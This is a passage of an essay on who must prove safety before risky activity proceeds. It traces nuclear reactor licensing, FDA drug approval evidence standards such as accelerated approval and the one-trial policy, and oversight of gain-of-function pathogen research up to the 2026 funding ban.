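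The operator must reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable". The courts explained this phrase in 1949, in a case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. An employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Under a 1974 Act, an employer facing prosecution must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

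British guidance suggests that an operator may have to make a safety change unless it costs more than about twice its benefits where risks to the public are low, or about ten times where they are high. The change in the example above costs three times what it saves, so the American regulator could not require it, but a British operator might have to pay for it. Neither country has had enough accidents to show which approach is safer.

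A safety case can also fail. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in his *Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. Those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they set out to document its safety instead of looking for dangers. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and neither the Ministry of Defence nor its independent adviser had checked the work properly. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases".

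His finding suggests that putting the burden of proof on the operator works only if someone with the time and expertise to reject the operator's case reads it.

### Did licensing make reactors expensive?

Reactor costs in the United States rose steeply from the late 1960s. The physicist Bernard Cohen blamed what he called regulatory ratcheting, and calculated that new requirements in the 1970s increased the steel in a typical plant by 41% and the piping by 50%. In 2016 Jessica Lovering and colleagues compared reactors finished before the Three Mile Island accident with those still under construction when it happened. The median cost of the second group was 2.8 times as high, even excluding interest. Licensing can also be expensive before construction begins. The developer NuScale spent more than $500 million preparing its application for a small reactor.

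In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed roughly 30% of the increase in the cost of American plants between 1976 and 1987 to safety requirements. Much of the rest came from engineering, supervision and falling productivity on site. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia are further evidence that costs also rise for reasons other than safety requirements. After the NRC licensed them in 2012, their cost grew from about $14 billion to about $35 billion, partly because of an unfinished design, poor workmanship and the bankruptcy of the main contractor.

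The two sides are partly measuring different things. Some of the engineering and supervision work surely consisted of paperwork for regulators, so 30% may be too low. But the evidence points more to changing requirements during construction than to the burden of proof. A developer can plan for a strict test if it stays the same.

### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress and President Trump have since tried to make licensing faster. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and set a 25-month deadline for some applications at existing nuclear sites. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. Applicants still had to show adequate protection, so the Act changed neither the burden of proof nor the safety standard.

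Trump's Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, gave the NRC 18 months to decide on any new reactor and a year to decide on extending the life of an existing one. A reactor still needs the NRC's approval even if the agency misses its deadline, but reviewers with less time may settle for weaker evidence.

The order also told the NRC to reconsider its assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, however small the dose. If the NRC instead assumed that low doses were harmless, it would calculate less harm from an accident. Applicants would then have less to prove, and the NRC would find backfits harder to justify. In 2021, the NRC had rejected petitions to drop the assumption. A 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers found that cancer deaths rose with dose, although the evidence is weakest for the smallest doses.

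A second order, issued the same day, told the Department of Energy to authorise test reactors itself, without an NRC licence. Developers still bear the burden of proof because they have to satisfy the department, but the department also promotes the technology, much as the AEC did before 1974. The order set a target of three working reactors by 4 July 2026. Four reactors, built by Antares, Valar Atomics, Deployable Energy and Aalo, met that deadline, according to the Department of Energy's *The Golden Era of American Nuclear Energy Has Arrived* (2026).

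The Antares test, at zero power, proved that the reactor can sustain a chain reaction. Because the reactor produced almost no heat, the test revealed little about whether the cooling would work in an accident. The Department of Energy wrote that the test confirmed that the reactor could operate safely, which is more than a zero-power test can show. The department said the fourth reactor's test was also at zero power. Acharya and Tamborrino (2026), in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors*, reported the achievement under a headline that added "Now comes the hard part."

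Evidence from these projects can now count towards a commercial licence. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that an NRC rule of October 2026 lets applicants reuse test data and analyses from the Energy and War Departments. Applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, and they still bear the burden of showing that they comply with NRC requirements.

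The NRC also completed a new set of licensing rules, Part 53, in 2026. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Final Rule* (2026) describes it as a "technology-inclusive" framework. Most existing rules assume a water-cooled reactor, so developers of other types had to seek exemptions or argue that particular rules did not apply. Part 53 relies more on risk assessment, which lets developers base their safety case on the hazards of their own design. They must still show that a plant is safe enough, and the safety goals are not meant to become looser, but calculations now carry more weight as evidence.

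Some checks on those calculations are becoming narrower. In November 2026 the NRC announced that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent panel that had questioned the Lake Erie reactor in 1956, would concentrate on new designs and other safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Larger changes were still proposals in the summer of 2026, including a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing that Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) called possibly the most consequential in a generation.

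Reviews had already become faster. In December 2025 NRC staff finished their safety review of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming after 18 months instead of the planned 27, and the commissioners approved a construction permit in early 2026. The company still needs an operating licence.

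## 1987 to 2026: less proof before approval for drugs

Reactor developers wanted faster reviews because delay cost them money, but some of the strongest pressure for faster drug reviews came from patients who expected to die before the reviews were over. In 1986 there was no approved treatment for AIDS. Researchers gave the drug AZT to 145 patients and a placebo to 137, and within a few months 19 people in the placebo group had died, compared with one on AZT. The researchers stopped the trial, and in March 1987 the FDA approved AZT based on that one study.

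Two months later the FDA issued a rule that let companies supply experimental drugs to seriously ill people outside trials. When the disease was immediately life-threatening, the agency could refuse only if there was no reasonable basis for concluding that the drug "may be effective". This was a far lower standard of proof than for approval. Activists still thought the FDA was too slow, and in October 1988 more than a thousand of them surrounded its headquarters in Maryland. They objected in particular to trials that gave dying people a placebo and then counted the deaths. From 1989 officials let patients take didanosine, another AIDS drug, if they could not join a trial of it. More than 20,000 did so before the FDA approved the drug in 1991.

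### Accelerated approval

The FDA approved didanosine mainly because it raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Nobody had yet shown that it helped patients live longer. The CD4 count was a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for how a patient feels, functions or survives. Surrogates save time because a tumour may shrink, or a blood count rise, years before anyone can tell whether patients live longer.

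In December 1992 the FDA turned this approach into a rule known as accelerated approval. It applies to drugs for serious diseases that offer an advantage over existing treatments, and it splits the proof in two:

1. **Before sale**, the company must show in controlled trials that the drug affects a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit.
2. **After sale**, it must run confirmatory trials to verify the benefit. The FDA can withdraw the drug if these trials fail or if the company does not pursue them with due diligence.

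The company carries the burden of persuasion before it can sell a drug, and the standard of proof is still substantial evidence. But the company has less to prove, and patients bear the risk that the surrogate endpoint is misleading.

Doctors had recently learned how large that risk could be. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. Researchers later compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in about 1,500 patients. The drugs improved the surrogate by suppressing irregular beats, but they also increased deaths, with 63 people dying on the drugs and 26 on the placebo.

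Approving HIV drugs on less proof was a risk, but it mostly worked. The FDA used accelerated approval for the first protease inhibitors in 1995 and 1996, and American AIDS deaths fell by more than half within two years as doctors combined them with older drugs. Some activists had already become uneasy about early approval, however. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, an offshoot of the group behind the 1988 protest, urged the FDA to demand a larger trial of the first protease inhibitor, because patients had several approved drugs but little idea how best to use them.

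### One trial instead of two

In 1997 Congress reduced the proof required for ordinary approvals as well. It let the FDA accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence" if the agency determined, "based on relevant science", that these were enough to establish effectiveness. Congress did not define confirmatory evidence, but it can include results in a related disease or from similar drugs, or laboratory evidence of how the drug works.

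Single-trial approvals then became common. The FDA approved 188 new drugs between 2005 and 2012, and about 37% of their approved uses rested on a single pivotal trial, meaning a main trial of effectiveness, according to a study cited by the trade publication Regulatory Focus. For drugs approved in 2018, the share was 42%. It was 65% for 37 drugs approved in 2022, according to Regulatory Focus (2023), and 66% in 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. Researchers count different drugs and trials, so the exact figures are not comparable, but the share has clearly risen. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that since 2017 the most common number of supporting studies per drug had been one.

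This is partly because more drugs now treat cancers and rare diseases, for which a second trial can be hard to fill or justify. The evidence also improved in one respect, trial length. Regulatory Focus reports that, in a comparison of approvals from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, the share supported by at least one trial of six months or longer rose by 20 percentage points. But fewer trials were randomised or double-blind, and companies relied more on surrogates.

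The best evidence on whether accelerated approvals are later shown to benefit patients concerns cancer. In 2024 Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, each with at least five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them, or 43%. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, often because the drug delayed tumour growth, which is itself a surrogate. Ten had been withdrawn and seven were unresolved. The 43% may understate how many of the drugs work, because some trials did not measure quality of life and patients in control groups often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which can hide a gain in survival. But after at least five years, companies had not shown either benefit in more than half of the cases.

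### Aducanumab

The most disputed accelerated approval was for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. It removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen ran two trials of identical design, each with more than 1,600 patients, and stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. The company later analysed the full data and found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, patients on the high dose had done slightly worse than those on placebo.

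In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favourable trial was enough to show that aducanumab worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, by switching to accelerated approval and treating the removal of amyloid as the surrogate. It had not asked the advisers about this, and three of them resigned, including Kesselheim. Biogen had until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial. It priced the drug at $56,000 a year, and about a third of patients on the high dose had brain swelling caused by the drug.

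The surrogate may have been reasonable, since a similar drug, lecanemab, later slowed decline by 27% in a trial of about 1,800 people, though the benefit was again small. The stronger criticism is that the FDA relied on a surrogate to approve aducanumab after two trials had already tested directly whether it slowed decline and produced conflicting results. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for aducanumab outside trials, so few people took it. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 before finishing the confirmatory trial.

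Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if the company does not complete the trial with due diligence, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes. Companies must also report their progress every six months.

### The 2026 default

In February 2026 FDA commissioner Martin Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced in a medical journal that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the "new default standard" for all new drugs. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million and predicted a surge in drug development. The FDA could still ask for a second trial if, for example,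 a drug had a vague mechanism or the first trial relied on a surrogate endpoint.

The company would still have to prove that its drug worked, but the burden of justifying the number of trials would shift. Previously, a company that wanted to run only one trial had to persuade the FDA that one was enough. Now reviewers would have to justify asking for another, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026).

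Prasad and Makary accepted the usual statistical argument that requiring two trials instead of one cuts the chance of approving an inert drug from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But they argued that the reduction matters most when companies test substances that have little reason to work, and that modern companies usually know a drug's target and can check that the drug reaches it.

That reply is partly right. If only 10% of the drugs in final trials work, as in the earlier example, about 22% of those that pass a single trial are useless. If half work, the figure is 3%. A little over half of drugs in final-stage trials go on to an application, so the 50% assumption is often closer to the truth. But success rates vary greatly between diseases. Between 2002 and 2012, companies tested 244 compounds against Alzheimer's disease, many aimed at a known target, and the FDA approved one.

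### When one large trial is as good as two

Makary also argued that one well-designed trial can have the same statistical power as two, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. This is true if the FDA requires a stronger result from that trial. For example, a company that can afford 1,000 patients could run two trials of 500, each with an 80% chance of detecting a drug that works, or put everyone in one trial and accept only a result that a useless drug would produce once in 1,600 attempts. The last column of the table adds a 5% chance that each trial, independently, has a hidden flaw that makes a useless drug look effective.

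| Requirement | Working drug passes | Useless drug passes by luck | Useless drug passes by luck or flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial of 500, usual threshold | 80% | 2.5% | 7.4% |
| Two trials of 500, usual threshold | 64% | 0.06% | 0.5% |
| One trial of 1,000, strict threshold | 77% | 0.06% | 5.1% |

If the only concern is a drug passing by luck, the large trial is the better choice because it protects just as well and misses fewer good drugs. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, former FDA commissioner Robert Califf similarly told Al-Faruque (2026) that the large heart trials he had worked on essentially met the statistical criteria of the two-trial approach. But Prasad and Makary did not say that a single trial would have to meet a stricter threshold.

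Making a trial larger does little to protect against hidden flaws. The investigators may handle the data badly, or the people in the trial may be unusual. A second trial protects against these problems if different investigators run it in a different setting.

If Biogen had run only the favourable trial of aducanumab, the result would have met the usual threshold but not the strict one. Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, would have met both. In its first trial, of 463 women, 36% of those on the drug gave birth early, compared with 55% on placebo. The probability of so large a difference arising by chance was well below one in 1,600. The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2011. In 2019 a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found early births in 23% of the treated group and 22% of the placebo group. The company argued that the second trial had enrolled women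 at lower risk, mostly outside the United States. Critics thought the placebo group in the first trial had an unusually high rate of early births. A larger first trial in the same clinics might not have resolved this dispute.

### The objections

According to Al-Faruque, Richard Pazdur, who had long led the FDA's cancer drug reviews and briefly ran its drug centre, said he left partly because of the one-trial policy and how officials had made it public. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked who had been consulted and what data the decision was based on. Kesselheim told STAT that the change was "self disempowerment", because the FDA could already accept one trial when two were impractical.

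Harpreet Singh, a former division director at the FDA, raised a more specific concern in BioSpace. She said that in common conditions such as diabetes or high cholesterol, even one large trial may not reveal all of a drug's benefits and risks. This is a good argument for testing drugs in more patients, for safety as well as effectiveness. By the rule of three, if no treated patient has a particular rare injury, halving the number of treated patients doubles the lowest rate of that injury that the trial can rule out.

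Lawyers disagreed about whether the FDA could make relying on one trial its default rather than an exception. The 1997 law lets the agency rely on one trial if it determines that the evidence is sufficient, which seems to require a judgement about each drug. Legal experts told STAT it was unclear whether the agency could ignore the two-trial standard. Patricia Zettler, a law professor at Ohio State University, pointed out that critics already thought the FDA used the exception too often. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, thought the law might be flexible enough. A one-trial default seems easier to defend if reviewers can set it aside for a particular drug.

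### Therapies for a handful of patients

Some treatments cannot have even one conventional trial. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy that they had designed for his own mutation. In February 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on a "plausible mechanism" framework for such individualised therapies. Arnold & Porter lists five things a company would need:

1. a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality that causes the disease;
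2. a therapy aimed at that abnormality or its immediate effects;
3. good records of how the disease develops without treatment;
4. confirmation that the therapy hit its target, for example by editing the gene;
5. an improvement in patients' health or in the course of the disease.

The third item replaces the control group. If untreated children always lose the ability to walk by age five, a few treated children who still walk at eight are strong evidence. The framework therefore suits diseases with a predictable course, because when a disease varies a lot, the same result could be luck. The legal standard is still substantial evidence. The FDA would probably also require companies to keep collecting data after approval, though the draft gives few details about how.

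In October 2026 the FDA went further and said it planned to "reimagine" how it regulates treatments for rare diseases (Jensen 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*). The physicians' group Doctors for America (2026) accepted flexibility in how companies generate evidence, but not "in whether a drug must be shown to work".

### From an article to a draft

Makary resigned in May 2026, and Prasad also left. In June the FDA issued a revised draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which kept the one-trial policy in a more careful form. Under the draft, a company with one ordinary trial would generally need strong confirmatory evidence from other controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Without that, its single trial would have to be "highly persuasive",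 with a large enough sample, a broad range of patients, and an important outcome such as death or irreversible harm. Evidence from early-stage research could then serve as confirmation.

The FDA also conceded in the draft that the usual statistical threshold may not adequately limit false positives in a single trial if there is little prior reason to expect the drug to work. But the agency would accept weaker statistical results in some circumstances, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

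In July Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, told Representative Diana DeGette that two other journal articles by Makary and Prasad, one on a type of cancer therapy and one on the plausible mechanism idea, were not FDA policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*). His statement did not cancel the February draft on plausible mechanisms, and the exchange did not concern the one-trial article.

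The FDA still labelled the June draft "not for implementation" in August and does not appear to have issued a final version since. Comments closed on 22 September. Diamantas has now left too, and Sara Brenner is taking over as acting commissioner after the White House withdrew a nominee for the permanent post (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). A company planning a several-year trial therefore cannot be sure which rule will apply when the trial ends.

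### Who chased the missing evidence

Before approval, a company loses sales for every month its trial runs late. After accelerated approval, it keeps selling the drug during the delay, and the trial's results might end those sales. Patients also have less reason to join a trial where they may get a placebo if their doctor can already prescribe the drug.

For years the FDA did little to counter this. In 2009 congressional auditors looked at 144 confirmatory studies the agency had requested since 1992. More than a third were still unfinished, and the FDA had never withdrawn a drug because of an unfinished study. It had waited nearly 13 years for evidence on midodrine, which raises blood pressure in people who faint when they stand up. The FDA proposed to withdraw midodrine in 2010, but about 100,000 Americans had taken it the year before, and many protested, so the agency backed down within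 weeks. Some patients may well have been benefiting, but nobody had done the studies that would have shown it.

Even after a drug failed its confirmatory trial, the FDA could take years to remove it. Makena stayed on sale for about four more years because its maker refused to withdraw it and was entitled to a hearing. The FDA proposed withdrawal and ordered it two and a half years later, in April 2023. Under the 2022 reform, the agency removed Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, within about eight months of proposing to do so. That case was easier because the company had already stopped selling the drug in the United States and patients in the confirmatory trial had tended to die sooner on it.

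The faster procedure applies only to accelerated approvals. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Regulatory Focus) found that the FDA often gave cancer drugs regular approval based on surrogates, which removed the "safety net of confirmatory trials". The maker of an individualised therapy, by contrast, may promise more evidence in good faith but never find enough patients to produce it.

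## 2011 to 2026: research that makes pathogens more dangerous

A drug company can sometimes sell a drug while it collects the missing evidence, but in gain-of-function research, collecting the evidence is itself the dangerous step. The term here means experiments expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful, which scientists do mainly to learn how an animal virus might start a human pandemic. If a virus altered in this way infected a laboratory worker and spread, it could kill people on other continents, and no authority could recall it.

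American law also gives the government less control over these experiments than over drugs or reactors. The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may hold certain listed pathogens and must approve a few kinds of experiment on them. Otherwise, the government's main means of control is refusing grants, which does not affect privately funded work. The benefit of the experiments is also harder to assess, because it is knowledge rather than a product. Grant applicants already had to persuade reviewers that a project was good science, and from 2011 people disputed whether they also had to show that it was worth the risk to everyone else.

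### The H5N1 papers

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* dates the start of the controversy to September 2011, when the virologist Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by another method. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. No rule had required either team to show beforehand that the benefits justified the risk of a pandemic.

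The main review came after the experiments were over, and it concerned publication. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the U.S. government, recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts and hearing a confidential briefing, the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Members thought the revised papers offered no immediate help to someone planning an attack and might help health officials recognise dangerous strains. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to send the missing details only to scientists who needed them. Both papers were out in full by June.

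In practice, the people who wanted to withhold the results had to justify doing so. The viruses already existed by the time of the review, so withholding the results would not have reduced the risk of an accident.

### From a voluntary halt to a funding pause

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days. They said they would use the time to explain its benefits and their safety measures, and they later extended the halt to about a year. No law required the halt, just as none had required scientists to pause recombinant DNA work before Asilomar, and the flu researchers decided for themselves when they had explained enough. When they ended the halt in January 2013, the HIV researcher Simon Wain-Hobson objected that the decision did not reflect the views of funders, governments or international organisations, according to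 *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* (Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues, 2022).

Researchers with American funding had to wait until February 2013, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, set seven conditions for funding such work on H5N1. The virus had to be one that could arise naturally, the question had to matter greatly for public health, and there had to be no feasible safer way to answer it. The other conditions covered laboratory safety, security, sharing of results and oversight. On paper, a project now had to pass a test of benefit as well as safety to get funding. The conditions applied only to H5N1 until that August, when HHS extended them to H7N9, another bird flu. That month, 22 virologists announced that they wanted to do similar experiments on H7N9. Klotz and Sylvester (2014),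 in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, pointed out that no international rules existed for deciding whether such work should go ahead.

Accidents at government laboratories in the summer of 2014 made it harder to rely on safety assurances. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wrongly believed that some anthrax samples were dead and sent them to less secure laboratories, where dozens of workers may have been exposed. Someone also found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. Nobody fell ill, and neither incident involved gain-of-function research.

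On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten of them. The rest were paused by default until the government had a policy. The government, rather than the researchers, paid for a study of the risks and benefits.

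### The dispute over the odds

Two months into the pause, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, published an estimate of the risk. It multiplied three quantities:

1. **Infections.** Reports to the CDC for 2004 to 2010 listed four accidental infections in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year.
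2. **Spread.** Models of outbreaks put the chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled epidemic at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying by 0.2% gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.
3. **Deaths.** They put the toll of such a pandemic at between 2 million and 1.4 billion. The upper figure is what would result if a third of the world's population caught the virus and 60% of them died.

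*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, gives the expected toll as 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Multiplying the two lowest inputs gives 200, not 2,000, but even that would be extraordinary for a research project.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same American reports but calculated that his work would cause a pandemic about once every 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. His estimate is about 3 million to 33 million times lower than the range of 0.01% to 0.1%.

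Part of the gap comes from the first input, because none of the four infections involved a virus, and Fouchier argued that they were weak evidence about the risk of flu research. Most of the gap comes from his allowance for safeguards that an average laboratory might lack. He described closed cabinets, protective clothing and masks, vaccination against the virus, and experienced staff who worked in pairs when handling animals. Seven independent safeguards that each cut the risk tenfold would together cut it by a factor of 10 million.

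Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, answered the first point with the rule of three. If there were no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as 3/2,044, or about 0.15%, not much below the 0.2% they had used. They added that accidental infections had occurred in or come from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan, and that laboratories around the world usually under-report infections.

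The allowance for safeguards is harder to test and, like early calculations of reactor risk, is vulnerable to common-cause failures. The CDC workers who received the anthrax samples did not take the usual precautions because they thought the bacteria were dead. Suppose a mistake like this makes every safeguard useless in one of every 1,000 situations that would cause an infection if there were no safeguards. The safeguards together can then reduce the risk by a factor of at most 1,000, however good each one is. If the chance of a pandemic was 0.01% per year before the allowance, it would still be at least one in 10 million per year after it. Even if Fouchier's laboratory was far safer than average, his estimate could therefore have been too low by a factor of more than 3,000.

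The two sides were also answering somewhat different questions. An average across laboratories is more useful for judging a policy that would let many teams do this work, while a funder considering one application would want to know about that team's precautions.

Neither side could settle the matter with data. By the rule of three, confirming even the lower estimate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 laboratory-years without a pandemic, and confirming Fouchier's estimate would take about 100 billion. Better reporting could improve the figure for infections. But the chance of spread and the number of deaths depend on how a virus that has never infected people would behave in them, which nobody could safely test.

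### The 2016 assessment

NIH hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to do the official study. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the firm put the chance of an accident in this research in the United States causing a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. That estimate covers the whole country, whereas the figures from Lipsitch and Inglesby are for a single laboratory. The article doubles the estimate to include deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four on the assumption that three-quarters of the research happens outside the United States, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year worldwide. At those rates, the chance of a pandemic would reach 50% after somewhere between just under 90 years and more than 4,000 years.

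The range was too wide to show whether the government should fund a particular project. The government had paid for the evidence, but much of what it needed did not exist. The firm had little evidence on how often laboratory workers make mistakes and drew partly on error rates from other industries. Two of its staff later called for basic research on the subject in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017).

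The advisory board concluded in May 2016 that a small subset of gain-of-function studies was risky enough to need extra oversight, but it did not recommend a general ban.

### Four projects in seven years

HHS adopted a new review framework in December 2017, and NIH lifted the funding pause. An agency considering a proposal likely to produce an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential had to refer it to an HHS panel, which applied eight criteria, including whether the potential benefits to society justified the risks. For these proposals, the burden of proof was on the researcher, who had to supply a risk-benefit analysis and a safety plan and received no money for the project during the review.

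The framework was rarely applied, however. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that NIH had referred four projects by July 2025. Researchers changed three to make them acceptable, and the fourth did not get funding. Over roughly the same period, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving pathogens and toxins covered by separate rules on research that others could misuse.

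Most of that work probably did not meet the framework's narrower definition, so the contrast does not prove that NIH missed dangerous projects. Some applicants may also have avoided the panel, since the NIH institute that funds most infectious disease research let them remove the parts of a proposal that would need the panel's review. But outsiders had little way to check, because the auditors found that HHS agencies did not publish important information about their risk reviews. They had earlier asked the department to disclose more about who its reviewers were. NIH was also in an awkward position, because it decided which of the projects it wanted to fund needed a stricter review.

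### Proving that knowledge is useful

A controlled trial can show whether a drug works, but no one can rerun a pandemic without an earlier experiment to see whether the experiment helped. Supporters of the H5N1 work argued that it identified genetic changes to watch for in wild viruses and could help scientists prepare vaccines. Lipsitch replied in Scientific American that the effect of a genetic change depends on the rest of the virus in ways scientists barely understood, and that attempts to predict pandemics had never identified a dangerous strain in advance.

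Ten years later, specialists still disagreed. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as evidence. Some scientists credit an experiment if it adds to a body of work that vaccine developers later draw on, while others credit it only if developers used the result directly. The first test would admit almost any study of a pathogen, and the second would exclude much basic research that later proved valuable.

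Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) proposed a stricter test in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. Drawing on the Nuremberg Code, the post-war statement of ethics for experiments on people, they argued that a project should go ahead only if its benefits outweigh its risks and safer research cannot provide the same benefits. This test seems right, because money for one study could go to another, such as monitoring viruses in animals. But to apply it, researchers must predict what both studies would discover. The HHS panel that reviewed projects under the 2017 framework found that, for two of them, no less risky method could feasibly answer the same question, though a critic could still doubt that the question was worth answering.

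The benefit a researcher must prove also depends on the disputed risk. Suppose a project has a one in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that would kill 10 million people. Its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. If natural pandemics of the same size have a 2% chance each year, they kill 200,000 people a year on average, so the project would have to prevent 0.5% of those deaths to offset its own expected toll. Under Fouchier's estimate of the risk, the expected toll is about 0.0003 deaths a year, and almost any benefit would be enough. The two sides could therefore agree about what they had learned from an experiment and still disagree about whether it was worth funding.

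### A policy that lasted no time at all

The COVID-19 pandemic made the issue far more political. Some members of Congress suspected the virus had come from a laboratory, while many scientists thought it had spread from animals. The question remained open, but the possibility of a laboratory origin created pressure for tighter rules. Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, told the Senate that each American policy on this research had been a reaction to the threat people perceived at the time.

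In May 2024 the White House published a policy that would have combined the rules on enhanced pathogens with those on research open to misuse. It covered more pathogens and made researchers and their institutions, rather than mostly funding agencies, responsible for first identifying risky projects. A government department would still have reviewed the most dangerous category. Agencies and universities had a year to prepare, and work continued under the older rules.

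The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing the White House science office to replace the policy within 120 days and agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that it was unclear whether the older policies still applied to research that the 2024 policy would have covered. The replacement came in July 2026, more than ten months late.

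By then NIH had suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials also stopped some antibody studies that had no direct connection with a pathogen. In 2014 the government had named three groups of viruses, but this time it suspended research before deciding what counted as dangerous.

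### The 2026 prohibition

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research instead of requiring a stricter review. It has no list of pathogens. Research falls under the ban if it has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and could have "significant negative societal consequences". The ban also covers creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Purely computational work is generally exempt.

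For research that might fall under the ban, the procedure has four steps:

1. Before applying, the lead researcher must state in writing whether the project is, or could be, dangerous gain-of-function research. The institution must certify the answer.
2. If it could be, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyse its risks and benefits. If an agency is interested, they also write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from crossing the line.
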